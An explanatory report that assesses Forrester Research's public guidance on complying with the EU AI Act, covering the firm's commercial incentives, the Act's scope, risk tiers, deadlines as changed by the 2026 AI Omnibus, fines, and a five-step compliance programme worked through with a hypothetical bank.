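# Forrester Research's guidance on complying with the EU AI Act and other AI rules

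## Who gives the advice, and the law it explains

Forrester Research is an American company that sells research and advice to business and technology managers. Since early 2024, some of its advice has covered the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Forrester helps companies decide which of their systems the law covers and what to do about them first, but it is not a law firm and its interpretation of the Act is not legally binding. In 2026 the EU adopted the AI Omnibus, an amendment that added a ninth banned practice and postponed the rules for high-risk AI, so some of Forrester's older material gives an outdated timetable.

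### What Forrester sells

The company was founded in 1983 and trades on Nasdaq. Forrester's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists revenue of $396.9 million for 2025, 8% less than the year before, and a staff of 1,474. About three quarters of the revenue came from research, 22% from consulting and 3% from events, where clients meet analysts and one another.

"Research" here mostly means a subscription called Forrester Decisions. A client signs a contract, typically for several years, that gives a set number of its executives access to forecasts, survey data, planning tools and evaluations of technology vendors. One series of evaluations, the Forrester Wave, sorts vendors into Leaders, Strong Performers, Contenders and Challengers. The contract also covers 30-minute "inquiries" and 50-minute "guidance sessions" with analysts, who held more than 31,000 of these in 2025. The average client's recurring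 contracts come to $160,000 a year, which gives an idea of the size of company Forrester has in mind when it writes about compliance.

Forrester sells to eleven kinds of manager, including chief information officers and chief information security officers. Its AI Act material is for the people who run privacy, security and risk programmes, and for the technology managers whose purchases those programmes must check. Forrester also sells to technology vendors and has sales teams that deal only with them. Some of the firms that pay for its research therefore make the products it evaluates.

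### The analysts

Most of Forrester's public guidance on the Act comes from Enza Iannopollo, a vice president and principal analyst on its Security & Risk team. Her official Forrester biography, *Enza Iannopollo*, describes her work with organisations on privacy programmes, data ethics and AI governance, and lists the CIPP/E, a professional certificate in European data protection. She came to AI from privacy, and a 2015 Forrester profile describes her research on how internet regulation and data privacy affect digital business, years before the EU had an AI law. According to a Forrester listing, she wrote in December 2024 about the €15 million fine that Italy's privacy regulator had imposed on OpenAI, partly because the company lacked a proper legal basis for using personal data to train its models.

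Other Forrester analysts cover related rules. Alla Valente follows American state law, and Forrester's *Alla Valente* lists AI risk and the checks that companies make on their suppliers among her specialities. In Forrester's *Drowning In Rules*, a post of May 2026, she described conflicting state laws and the lack of a single federal requirement, and announced a client report on the subject that she had written with Iannopollo. An earlier post, Forrester's *A Patchwork Of US AI Regulations Is Here*, refers readers to Valente for questions about risk and compliance, and to another analyst, Michele Goetz, for questions about the effect on their own organisation. Jeff Pollard writes about AEGIS, Forrester's framework for governing and securing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

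### What the public can read

The free material on the Act is small enough to list:

- Early 2024: Forrester's *It’s Time For The EU AI Act*, a blog post from the last months before adoption, on the purpose of the law and the first steps towards compliance.
- 2024, after the European Parliament's vote in March: an episode of the podcast *What It Means*, for which Forrester published notes. Iannopollo explains whom the Act covers and gives examples of its risk categories.
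- 23 July 2025: Forrester's *AI Regulations Clear Major Hurdles On Both Sides Of The Atlantic*, by Iannopollo, on the European Commission's refusal at that time to delay the Act and on the defeat of a proposed freeze on American state laws.
- 5 August 2025: Forrester's *The Clock Didn’t Stop*, also by Iannopollo, on the rules for companies that make general-purpose models.
- 18 March 2026: Forrester's *The Future Is Now*, in which Iannopollo argues that periodic risk assessments cannot keep up with AI agents and that companies need to watch what agents do as they do it.
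- 14 October 2026: a further post by Iannopollo on responsible AI, *Embrace Responsible AI To Forge The Trusted Future*, which appears on the page where Forrester collects her work.

The last two show a change of subject. In 2024 and 2025 Iannopollo was mainly explaining the AI Act. By 2026 she was writing about "responsible AI", Forrester's term for a category of software that keeps a company's AI systems explainable, accountable and trustworthy. A company might buy such software whether or not the Act required anything of it.

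Forrester reserves its detailed work for paying clients, including its main report on the Act, *How To Approach The EU AI Act*. Under Forrester's *Research Usage Policy*, a licence holder may read and download such reports but may not pass the files on, even to a colleague who has a licence. However, most current licences include a sharing function that covers up to ten reports a year and up to 25 colleagues. Only clients can book the analysts or put questions to Forrester AI, a chatbot that answers from the company's research. Forrester's citation policy lets companies that are not clients cite its blogs and press releases, with approval, and little else. News organisations come under separate rules.

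Outsiders can therefore see Forrester's general view of the Act much more easily than the firm's method. In the early 2024 post, Forrester tells companies to work out their own way of classifying AI systems, warns them to expect "a lot of trial and error", and leaves the details to research that was still in preparation.

### Who gains when the advice is urgent

Nearly every one of these posts ends with an invitation to book a session. The July 2025 post addresses existing clients, whose contracts already include sessions, so Forrester earns no extra fee from a booking. It benefits when those clients renew, and a long and complicated European law gives them a reason to keep calling. The company kept 77% of its client companies in 2025, and Forrester (2026) reported in July that the annual value of its recurring contracts had fallen by 3% in a year, to $283.2 million. For readers who are not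 yet clients, the invitation is an advertisement.

Forrester also earns money from vendors by selling "reprints", licences to distribute one of its reports. Its *Reprints FAQ* recommends them as a way to "power your demand generation". A software company chooses a report, receives a link and puts it on its website. If the company wants sales leads, it can ask readers to enter their name and contact details in a registration form before they see the report. Forrester does not collect those details itself.

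Software vendors use *How To Approach The EU AI Act* in their marketing. Collibra, which sells software for managing data and AI, invites visitors to "unlock" the report on a page titled *How to approach the EU AI Act Forrester report*. The page advertises the report's practical steps and its account of the Act's scope and enforcement timeline. BigID, which sells data security and privacy software, offers a Forrester report of the same title in BigID's *How to Approach the EU AI Act*. Both companies have a commercial interest in reaching readers who have just learned that they have compliance work to do.

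Forrester's *Reprint Rights*, a guide for clients, forbids buyers of a reprint from changing the report or using wording that suggests an endorsement. Forrester also sells add-ons that let the vendor write an introduction, place company information after the report and pin notes of up to 300 characters, each with a link, in the margin. Forrester approves these additions before they appear, but someone who reads the report on a vendor's site may still find an independent analysis of the law with a sales message before and after it.

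When a report is more than 18 months old, Forrester's account staff ask the analysts whether the findings are still accurate before selling a reprint. That check matters a good deal for a report that includes an enforcement timeline, now that the AI Omnibus has moved the main deadlines.

Forrester has published rules to address suspicions of bias. Its *Integrity Policy* states, "Client companies cannot purchase research coverage or favorable opinions." Employees may not join company boards or endorse products, and they may accept only reasonable travel expenses for vendors' events. Consulting work that compares named products stays confidential to the client that ordered it. Forrester's *Fact-based research. Objective advice* adds that the business producing commissioned marketing content is separate from research and has no influence on which vendors the analysts include or how they score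 them. Forrester also cites the anger of vendors that did badly, writing that some have threatened to take their business away or have taken legal action when an evaluation did not rank them as leaders.

These are Forrester's own assurances, and they address the risk that a vendor might buy a better score. That risk hardly arises in the posts on the AI Act, which rank no products, but it is greater in the work on responsible AI. Forrester's market overview for the second quarter of 2026 names 30 vendors, and at least two soon publicized their inclusion, RecordPoint in *Responsible AI fails without a governed data layer* and Airia in a 2026 post. Other vendors had refused to take part. Iannopollo's March 2026 post reports that they considered responsible AI an old idea and saw no need for a new market under an old name. She agreed with them about the name but defended the market.

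The integrity rules do not cover a subtler incentive. Forrester and its vendor clients both benefit when the law seems demanding and imminent, even if no vendor pressures an analyst. Any effect would most likely appear in emphasis, such as how near a deadline sounds or how many companies a rule seems to cover. Nothing in the public material proves that this incentive has distorted a particular interpretation. Readers can guard against it by checking each interpretation against the Act itself, and the European Commission runs a free information platform and a service desk to help them.

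### The Act in outline

The European Commission's *AI Act* page says the law is meant to let Europeans trust AI by controlling uses that put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. The Commission gives the example of a job applicant rejected by an AI system whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct. The applicant may be unable to find out whether the decision was unfair, and the Commission thinks older laws did not deal with that problem well enough.

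Duties depend first on a company's role. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work. When a bank buys a credit-scoring tool, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank commissions the tool and runs it under its own name, it is also the provider and takes on the heavier duties. Most of Forrester's clients are deployers for most of their AI, though some will be both.

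The rules also depend on what the system is for, and the Act sorts uses into four risk tiers. It bans uses with unacceptable risk, such as social scoring. The Commission now counts nine prohibited practices, the newest of which covers AI that produces non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. High-risk uses, such as software that sorts CVs for recruiters, are legal under strict conditions. Limited-risk uses carry a duty of openness, so a company with a customer chatbot must make sure customers know they are dealing with a machine. Everything else, such as a spam filter, carries minimal or no risk, and the Act adds no specific requirements for it.

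The tier depends on how a technology is used, so the same technology can fall into several tiers at once. A language model raises few issues under the Act when it drafts advertising copy, but is part of a high-risk system when it ranks job applicants. Forrester made this point in its early 2024 post, and its advice therefore starts with a list of what each system does.

General-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as those behind the well-known chatbots, do not fit that scheme because they can do many different tasks, and nobody can say in advance what people will use them for. Their providers have separate duties whatever the eventual use, such as publishing a summary of the training data. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice that explains how providers can meet their duties on transparency, copyright and safety. A company that only uses such a model does not take on these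 duties, but it can ask its supplier for the resulting documents.

Enforcement follows the same division. The AI Office, a body within the European Commission, supervises the providers of GPAI models, and the Commission's power to fine them dates from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm King & Spalding (2025). National authorities in each member state handle most of the rest, including the employer with the CV-sorting software. The Omnibus has since given the AI Office its own "sandbox", in which companies can test systems under supervision, according to Verfassungsblog (2026).

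In early 2024 Forrester told readers to expect the AI Act to be enforced like the EU's privacy law, with independent authorities in each country and a central body to guide them. The comparison is fair for the national authorities but works less well for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The privacy law's central board coordinates national regulators and does not fine companies itself, whereas under the AI Act the European Commission deals with model providers directly.

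## How Forrester reads the Act's scope, risk tiers, deadlines and fines

Forrester's public material explains which companies the AI Act covers, how the law classes their AI systems, when the duties start and what a breach could cost. Its account of scope and risk tiers is broadly right, with some loose wording, but the timetable it published in 2025 no longer holds for high-risk AI.

### Whom the Act covers

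In Forrester's 2024 podcast, Iannopollo says the Act is "for everybody." She says it covers companies that want to sell AI systems in the EU, anyone who uses a system there, and companies that run their AI elsewhere but use its results on the European market. The last group includes firms that may never have thought of themselves as subject to EU law, a warning Forrester repeated in both of its summer 2025 posts.

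Her list closely follows Article 2, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 2 Scope*. The article covers providers that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, and deployers located in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". A recruitment firm in Toronto with no European office falls under that clause if it uses AI to rank applicants for a client in Dublin. Importers, distributors and manufacturers that sell an AI system together with their own product also have duties.

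"Everybody" still overstates the Act's scope. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists the main exceptions in its *Frequently Asked Questions*: private use, research and testing before a system reaches the market, and systems developed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The research exception matters most to businesses, because it lets a development team build and test a prototype without meeting the Act's requirements. Separate rules apply to testing a high-risk system in real-world conditions.

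The AI Omnibus has since narrowed the Act's scope for manufacturers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added machinery to the products to which only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery law instead. By 2 August 2027, it must also specify where other product laws already protect people as well as the Act does, so that manufacturers don't have to do the same work twice.

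In its early 2024 post, Forrester described the scope more loosely, as covering any organisation in an "AI value chain" whose products or services touch the EU market. That could mislead an exporter. Suppose a factory in Ohio plans its shifts with AI and ships its goods to Germany. Its products touch the EU market, but the Act's test is where people use the AI's output, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* defines as "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". The shift plan is used only in Ohio, so on the plain wording the Act does not cover that use. Regulators and courts may read "used in the Union" more broadly, but the phrase is still a better test than where the goods go.

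Iannopollo went further in March 2024, when she told the technology news site ITPro that most global organisations using AI "must – and will – comply with the Act". The "must" is reasonable for a multinational with European staff or customers, which is how ITPro's *How will the EU AI Act affect businesses?* presents it. But how much work such a company faces depends on the risk its AI carries. If all of it is minimal-risk, the company's main duty under the Act is AI literacy, meaning that staff should understand the systems they work with. The Omnibus softened even this duty, so companies must now "take measures to support" literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

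Forrester also overstates how unusual the law is. It called the Act the first binding legislation on AI in a 2024 post, and "the only binding global framework for trustworthy AI" in an August 2025 post. The European Commission claims only that the Act is the first *comprehensive* legal framework on AI. The Act is EU law, though it reaches far beyond the EU, and other jurisdictions have their own AI safeguards. Less than two weeks before the August post, Forrester itself had named California, Colorado and New York as pioneers of such safeguards.

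### Rules on uses, with exceptions

The Commission's lists support Forrester's point that the rules depend on how AI is used rather than on the technology. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, for example, but treats it as high-risk in other settings.

The principle fits general-purpose models less well. Forrester reported in August 2025 that the EU's guidelines help to identify them by the computing power used in training, which is a measure of the technology. The newest ban, on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material, also depends partly on how a system is built. A general image generator falls under it if its design makes such output foreseeable and reproducible and its provider has not installed adequate safeguards. For a deployer, only the purpose counts. An advertising agency that uses a poorly protected generator for ordinary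 pictures does not break the ban, although the provider may have.

The podcast notes contain a more serious error. They give social scoring as an example of a banned practice and describe it as sorting people by sensitive traits such as their politics or sexual orientation. This appears to confuse two separate bans. The Commission lists social scoring separately from biometric categorisation, which means using data about the body, such as a face or voice, to deduce certain protected characteristics, including political views and sexual orientation. The error may come from whoever wrote the notes, which summarise the conversation rather than transcribe it. Even so, a retailer whose cameras guess customers' sexual orientation from their faces could read the notes, conclude that it gives nobody a score, and miss the ban that applies to it.

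Iannopollo probably also goes too far on copyright when she says, according to the notes, that companies that train AI on copyrighted material "will need to secure permission from the right holders". The Act has a weaker requirement, that providers of general-purpose models have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. That law lets developers mine text and data from works they can lawfully access, but they need permission if the owner has reserved the rights. The Act does not create a general duty to license every work, so her remark summarizes it poorly. Her advice is still cautious practice, because lawyers have disputed how far the mining exception covers generative AI.

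The August 2025 post has a similar problem with the summaries of training data that model providers must publish. It says companies using the models "must obtain these summaries" from providers' websites and distribution channels. Customers have good reasons to read the summaries, but only providers have a legal duty concerning them.

Both 2025 posts recommend the "risk pyramid", the familiar diagram of the Act's four tiers, as a base for a company's own risk assessments. It is a sensible first sort because it quickly shows which systems might be illegal and which need a lawyer's attention. But the pyramid ranks dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights, and companies face other risks too. A company that used only the pyramid would give hardly any attention to an assistant that drafts contracts, which could leak trade secrets and still sit on the bottom tier.

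A system whose use is on the Act's high-risk list can also fall outside the high-risk tier if its provider concludes that it poses no significant risk. The system must meet the Act's conditions, and the provider must document its assessment before sale and register the system. For AI inside products, the Omnibus narrowed the definition of a "safety component". Software that only makes a medical device more convenient to operate no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger someone. The podcast correctly described medical devices as a possible high-risk use, but a manufacturer has to examine what the AI in each device does.

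### The timetable before and after the Omnibus

The original dates below come from an earlier version of the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, whose last date was 2 August 2027. The current version ends a year later. The Omnibus text confirms both new dates for high-risk AI.

| Rules | Original date | What Forrester said | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|---|
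| Prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | Early 2024: six months after the Act takes effect. July 2025: "already under enforcement" | 2 February 2025 for the first eight; 2 December 2026 for the ninth |
| Duties of GPAI providers | 2 August 2025 | July and August 2025: starting on time | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Early 2024: no separate date, only a general one 24 months after the Act takes effect | 2 August 2026, with a transition to 2 December 2026 for marking AI-generated content |
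| Standalone high-risk systems, such as CV-sorting software | 2 August 2026 | Early 2024: perhaps 36 months after publication. July 2025: timeline "remains intact" | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | The same two statements | 2 August 2028 |

Two of the entries have transition rules for products already on the market. Providers whose general-purpose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the consolidated law in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The extra months for marking synthetic content apply only to providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026.

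Forrester's first timetable was wrong for many of its readers. Its early 2024 post said that high-risk duties "may" have a 36-month window and told readers to look closely at the timeline. In the adopted Act, that window applied only to AI in regulated products. An employer using CV-sorting software had 24 months, and would have started late if it had planned around the longer period.

Forrester's July 2025 phrase "already under enforcement" was also inaccurate, because it didn't distinguish between when a duty begins and when an authority can act on a breach. Companies had been obliged to follow the bans and the literacy duty since February. But member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would police the Act, and the Commission gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement for both.

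The larger problem with the 2025 posts came from a political dispute over the Act's deadlines. Technology lobbyists had spent months asking the EU to "stop the clock" by postponing the parts of the Act that did not yet apply. According to Forrester, the Commission formally rejected the idea in July and said enforcement would proceed as originally announced. Iannopollo told readers to prepare for the existing deadlines. In August, *The Clock Didn't Stop* added that the EU had "held firm on its timeline".

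She was right about the rules that were about to start. The duties of general-purpose model providers began on 2 August 2025 as planned, and a company that had counted on a delay would have been wrong. But the posts also described the whole timetable as intact. The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, fifteen weeks after the second post.

The change then took most of a year. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* records a provisional deal with the European Parliament on 7 May 2026 and the Council's final approval on 29 June. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case. That was six days before the main high-risk rules would have begun, so companies had to keep preparing for the original deadline even after politicians had agreed to move it.

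The European Union justifies the delay by pointing out that technical standards were late, as were many of the national authorities that would supervise companies. Without the standards, providers would have had to meet the requirements before anyone had settled the technical details of how to do so. *EU's AI Regulatory Pivot* (Fattahi, 2025) gives a more political explanation, calling the proposal a significant retreat driven by pressure from the United States and competition from China. Both explanations could be true, since late standards made a delay easier to defend, whatever else persuaded the Commission to propose one.

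Forrester could not have been expected to predict the exact date of the amendment, but it could have warned clients that the later deadlines were less certain than the next one. In the July post, the heading on the proposed freeze of American state laws reads "Defeated, For Now", but the section on the EU has no similar qualification.

Forrester appears to have published no free response to the Omnibus, and its 2025 posts have no note about the new dates. Clients may have received a revised timetable in client-only research. Readers who rely on the public posts will need to use the high-risk dates in the table instead.

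The later dates do not excuse companies from the rest of the Act, and the National Law Review warns organisations against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause. Preparation for the high-risk rules has also continued. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that, from 2 December 2027, some deployers will have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027.

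Forrester's free posts do not mention an exemption that matters a great deal to buyers of existing software. High-risk systems already on the market when the new duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, and providers can keep selling copies of the same unchanged model. An employer could keep using an old CV-sorting tool after December 2027 without meeting the new high-risk duties, while a competitor that bought a newly launched one would have to meet them. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030.

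### What a fine could cost

The podcast notes give one figure for penalties, up to 7% of global revenue for the most severe offences. That is correct, but it applies only to banned practices. For larger companies, the maximum fine for these is 7% or €35 million, whichever is higher. Breaches of most other duties, including those on high-risk systems and transparency, can be fined up to 3% or €15 million. A company that gives authorities incorrect or misleading information can be fined up to 1% or €7.5 million.

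A hypothetical company with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million for a banned practice, because 7% of its turnover is more than the fixed sum of €35 million. For a breach of the high-risk duties, the ceiling would be 3% of turnover, or €60 million, which is more than the fixed €15 million. The fixed sums exceed the percentages only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, the point at which 7% equals €35 million and 3% equals €15 million. These calculations are this report's own, not Forrester's or the EU's.

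For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts. The Omnibus partly extended this rule to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that category. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million now faces a fine of at most €3 million for breaching the high-risk duties, down from €15 million. The extension does not cover banned practices, for which the same company still faces a fine of up to €35 million.

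The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models, with a separate ceiling of 3% or €15 million. Under its *Article 101*, the Commission must show that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and must hear the provider's side before deciding. The amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and on any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

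The Omnibus added daily penalties for companies that defy the AI Office, for example by refusing an inspection. These penalties apply only to AI systems that the office directly supervises, such as a chatbot built by the same company as the model behind it. The limit is 5% of average daily turnover, or about €274,000 a day for a company with €2 billion in annual turnover.

Actual fines may be lower than these ceilings. National authorities handle most cases, and the Act requires penalties to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99 Penalties*). Governments may also provide for warnings and other non-monetary measures. The Act sets no ceiling for breaches of the literacy duty, so any penalty for them depends on national law.

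For an ordinary Forrester client, such as a bank with a credit-scoring tool or an employer with recruitment software, the 3% ceiling is more useful for planning than the 7% one. The 7% figure gets a board's attention, but it applies to banned systems, which ITPro noted in 2024 few companies are likely to run.

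## The compliance programme Forrester recommends

Forrester has not published a free checklist for the AI Act, but its posts and articles since 2024 describe five pieces of work: listing AI systems, sorting them by risk, reducing the risks, preparing staff and informing users, and collecting evidence from suppliers. This section puts them in that order because each step uses the results of earlier ones. In a 2024 article for Business Reporter, however, Forrester's Iannopollo divides the work into "chapters" that a company can run at the same time, once it has assembled a team from IT, data science, legal and risk management with the support of senior executives.

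A hypothetical example, which is not Forrester's, shows how the steps fit together. A European bank buys a system that scores loan applicants. A statistical model in the system predicts whether an applicant will repay, and a general-purpose language model made by another company reads the applicant's payslips and bank statements.

### Step 1: Make an inventory

Forrester puts the inventory first because a company cannot sort its uses of AI by risk until it knows what they are. Each entry should record what the system does, whom it affects, who supplied it and whether the company is its provider or deployer, because product names alone are not enough to sort by risk.

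Inventories usually fail because they are incomplete. VentureBeat's *Forrester’s 2024 predictions report warns of AI shadow pandemic* describes employees adopting AI tools without permission. These tools won't appear in purchasing records. Updates can also add AI features to software that a company has owned for years. In May 2026 Forrester told companies to bring this "embedded AI" into their governance and risk programmes.

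The bank's purchasing department knows about the scoring system but may not know about the language model inside it. The inventory should list both, as well as the public chatbot that a branch employee has been pasting applicants' letters into.

### Step 2: Design a way to classify each use

In early 2024, Forrester told companies to design their own classification tools, when no official one existed. Digital Watch's *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act* describes a Commission draft, opened for comment in 2026, that uses examples to show how the high-risk criteria apply. Companies can now start from these examples and limit "trial and error" to borderline cases.

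A company that puts a banned use in the bottom tier risks the Act's largest fines, while one that puts a spam filter in too high a tier only wastes some staff time.

The bank's loan-scoring system is fairly clearly high-risk, because the Act's high-risk list includes AI that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals. The list makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, so it does not cover the bank's fraud detector. It also does not cover a tool that scores only companies. The loan-scoring system's supplier cannot use the exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk, because that exemption excludes systems that profile people.

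### Step 3: Assess and reduce the risks

Forrester names transparency, IT security, data governance and risk management as the four critical areas for high-risk systems. In her 2024 article, Iannopollo advises companies to trace where their data came from, check its quality, and measure whether their systems produce biased or unfair results. She calls measurement one of the main challenges, since the technical standards lacked detail.

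In February 2026, the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* reported that the EU's draft standard on AI risk management had not yet reached public enquiry. A company that measures bias before the standards are ready has to choose its own measures and may have to replace them later.

Forrester's public advice also tends not to separate providers' duties from deployers'. The supplier of the scoring system must manage the training data and write the technical documentation. The bank is responsible for how it uses the system, including the data it enters and the people who oversee the results. The bank might compare rejection rates between groups of applicants and test the language model on payslips in unusual formats, because a misread salary could lead to someone being refused a loan.

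The bank must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27, a duty that Forrester's free posts do not explain. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A bank that buys an existing product may be exempt under the exemption for systems already on the market.

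The assessment must describe:

- the process in which the bank will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- the groups of people whom the system is likely to affect;
- the specific harms they may suffer;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- what the bank will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) set out elements for a model template. The European Commission released an official draft on 16 November 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the draft turns the items in Article 27 into questions, and an explanatory notice covers who must do the assessment and when. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it, send the results to the market surveillance authority, and update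 their answers when circumstances change. The Commission also plans an automated version on its information platform. The bank can practise with the draft now, but the questions may change after the consultation.

Organisations may already have much of the material for a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). EU privacy law requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for high-risk processing of personal data, and *Article 27* of the AI Act provides for cross-references to it. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page Catalan form, combines the two assessments but has users determine separately whether each is necessary.

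The draft template still leaves the bank to judge how serious each risk is. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, offers EU-funded researchers a method for doing this, though the document is not official EU guidance. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that the method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores or averaging across rights. The rule against averaging would help the bank, since good data security does nothing for an applicant whom the system rejects because of her ethnicity.

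### Step 4: Train staff and inform people

Iannopollo's reason for training goes beyond the Act's general literacy duty. A high-risk system needs human overseers with enough competence, authority and training. A loan officer may complete a general online course and still be unable to recognise a bad score. Authority matters as much as knowledge, because an officer who has to explain every rejected score to a manager will soon stop rejecting them.

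In her article, she also advises companies to tell consumers and employees when they use AI, and to prepare the "instructions" that must accompany certain systems. These should include the outcomes predicted in the risk assessment and the remedies for them. For high-risk systems, the provider must write the instructions and the deployer must follow them.

The bank should therefore get the instructions before it designs its training. If the instructions include a warning that scores are unreliable for people with short credit histories, loan officers need to know that and have a procedure for such cases. The bank must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them.

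### Step 5: Collect evidence from suppliers

In two posts from summer 2025, Forrester warns that the duties of general-purpose AI (GPAI) providers will affect their customers' third-party risk management, whether customers buy a model directly or get it inside another product. In the August post, Forrester directs every company to three EU documents, which are meant for model providers but which buyers can use to draw up questions.

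**The Commission's guidelines.** The first step is to check whether a product contains a general-purpose model. The July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold of 10²³ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used in training, for models that can generate language, images or video. The bank's language model qualifies, but its statistical model does not because it only predicts repayment. The bank therefore can't use the other two documents to learn how the system calculates a score, and needs the scoring supplier's instructions and test results instead.

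Forrester also recommends using the Commission's guidelines to determine which modifications turn a customer into a provider. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. A bank that fine-tunes a large language model on a few thousand payslips would stay far below it. The guidelines are not binding, but they show how the Commission intends to enforce the law.

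A buyer can ask whether the model's provider has signed the code of practice, and which parts. Forrester lists OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter in 2025. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model. Under the Act, the model provider must give documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems, but not to those systems' users. The bank therefore has to ask the scoring supplier for the documentation, preferably in the contract.

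The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains one of the chapter's commitments, under which a provider must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The bank could ask who holds these responsibilities for its model and what resources they have. A provider may refuse to share details with a small customer, but a vague answer would still be useful.

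Providers must use a set template to summarise their training data. The template covers every stage of training and the types of data used, such as web pages, licensed datasets, users' content and synthetic data. Forrester tells customers to expect an updated summary at least every six months if the provider adds substantial new datasets.

If the summary lists content from the provider's users, the bank should check whether its own contract keeps applicants' documents out of training. Heavy use of web-scraped material is a reason to ask about copyright claims and who would pay for them. The bank has to test for itself whether the model reads a Polish payslip as accurately as a French one, because a summary of sources cannot show this.

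In the May 2026 post, Valente tells companies to ask suppliers for evidence, test their claims, and back up expectations with contract clauses, monitoring and escalation procedures. For the bank, useful clauses would require the supplier to give notice before changing the language model, report incidents within a set time, and let the bank run tests on past applications whose outcomes the bank knows. Forrester had warned in early 2024 that a supplier's assurance would not protect a company that used AI outside the terms of that assurance. Forrester applied the same standard of checking to free open-source AI, which may have no supplier to ask.

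The information in a provider's documents is self-reported. Uuk summarises a November 2026 open letter arguing that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on self-declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. Both companies are on Forrester's list of signatories to the code, so buyers should still question providers that have signed it.

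Independent checks may become easier to obtain. According to CIO Dive, California adopted two laws in September 2026, one on how outside organisations can verify AI systems and one creating a state registry of AI auditors. Both cover compliance with California law, so a certificate would not prove compliance with the AI Act, but a European buyer could still ask to see the results.

### Who should do the work

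Forrester often gives privacy teams a leading role. In Forrester's *Five Privacy Trends To Consider For Data Privacy Day 2026* (2026), Iannopollo argues that these teams already have the processes and expertise for AI risk assessments and training. She recommends starting with privacy management software. The post draws on Forrester's Business Privacy Survey, 2025, in which AI governance and the management of AI risks tied as privacy teams' top priorities. Three quarters of privacy decision-makers expected bigger budgets in 2026, and 60% of respondents also used money from other departments. The post gives no sample size, and its figures on priorities and budgets are not evidence that privacy teams would do the job better than anyone else.

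The case for using privacy officers is good where an assessment overlaps with privacy law, as it does at the bank, but weaker for discrimination or access to essential services, which are not mainly privacy questions. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, wants the people who assess fundamental rights to have relevant expertise or to seek help. A privacy officer could coordinate the bank's assessment, but would need help from a discrimination lawyer and someone who understands the scoring model.

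Forrester's analysts differ on which department to start with. Atlan's *Inside Our Conversation with Forrester's Lead Analyst on Data Governance* reports Raluca Alexandru's advice to extend the work of data governance teams to AI instead of creating a separate function. Forrester's *Strategic AI Readiness* puts more weight on named roles, such as governance leads and model owners. For the AI Act, a named owner for each system probably matters more than the department that owner belongs to. Senior managers also need to be involved, but a figure from November 2026 suggests many are not. Only 42% of AI decision-makers said their organisation's official AI strategy included governance, according to *Kasia Jakimowicz*, Forrester's page for that AI governance analyst.

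### Rules outside the EU

Loeb & Loeb's *States forging ahead with new AI laws despite federal opposition* (2026) counts 44 US states with at least one AI law. In July 2025, Forrester told companies to track state proposals, their status and their compliance dates. The advice is sound, but companies also need to know which laws they can ignore.

In *From Veto To Victory* (October 2025), Forrester says that companies which only deploy or use AI are not subject to SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models. The post describes the law as covering large developers with revenue above $500 million, which is slightly too narrow. Developers whose models pass a computing threshold must publish transparency reports, and those that also exceed the revenue figure have further duties, including detailed safety frameworks (MultiState, 2025). Most Forrester clients are buyers and can treat these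 publications as more supplier evidence.

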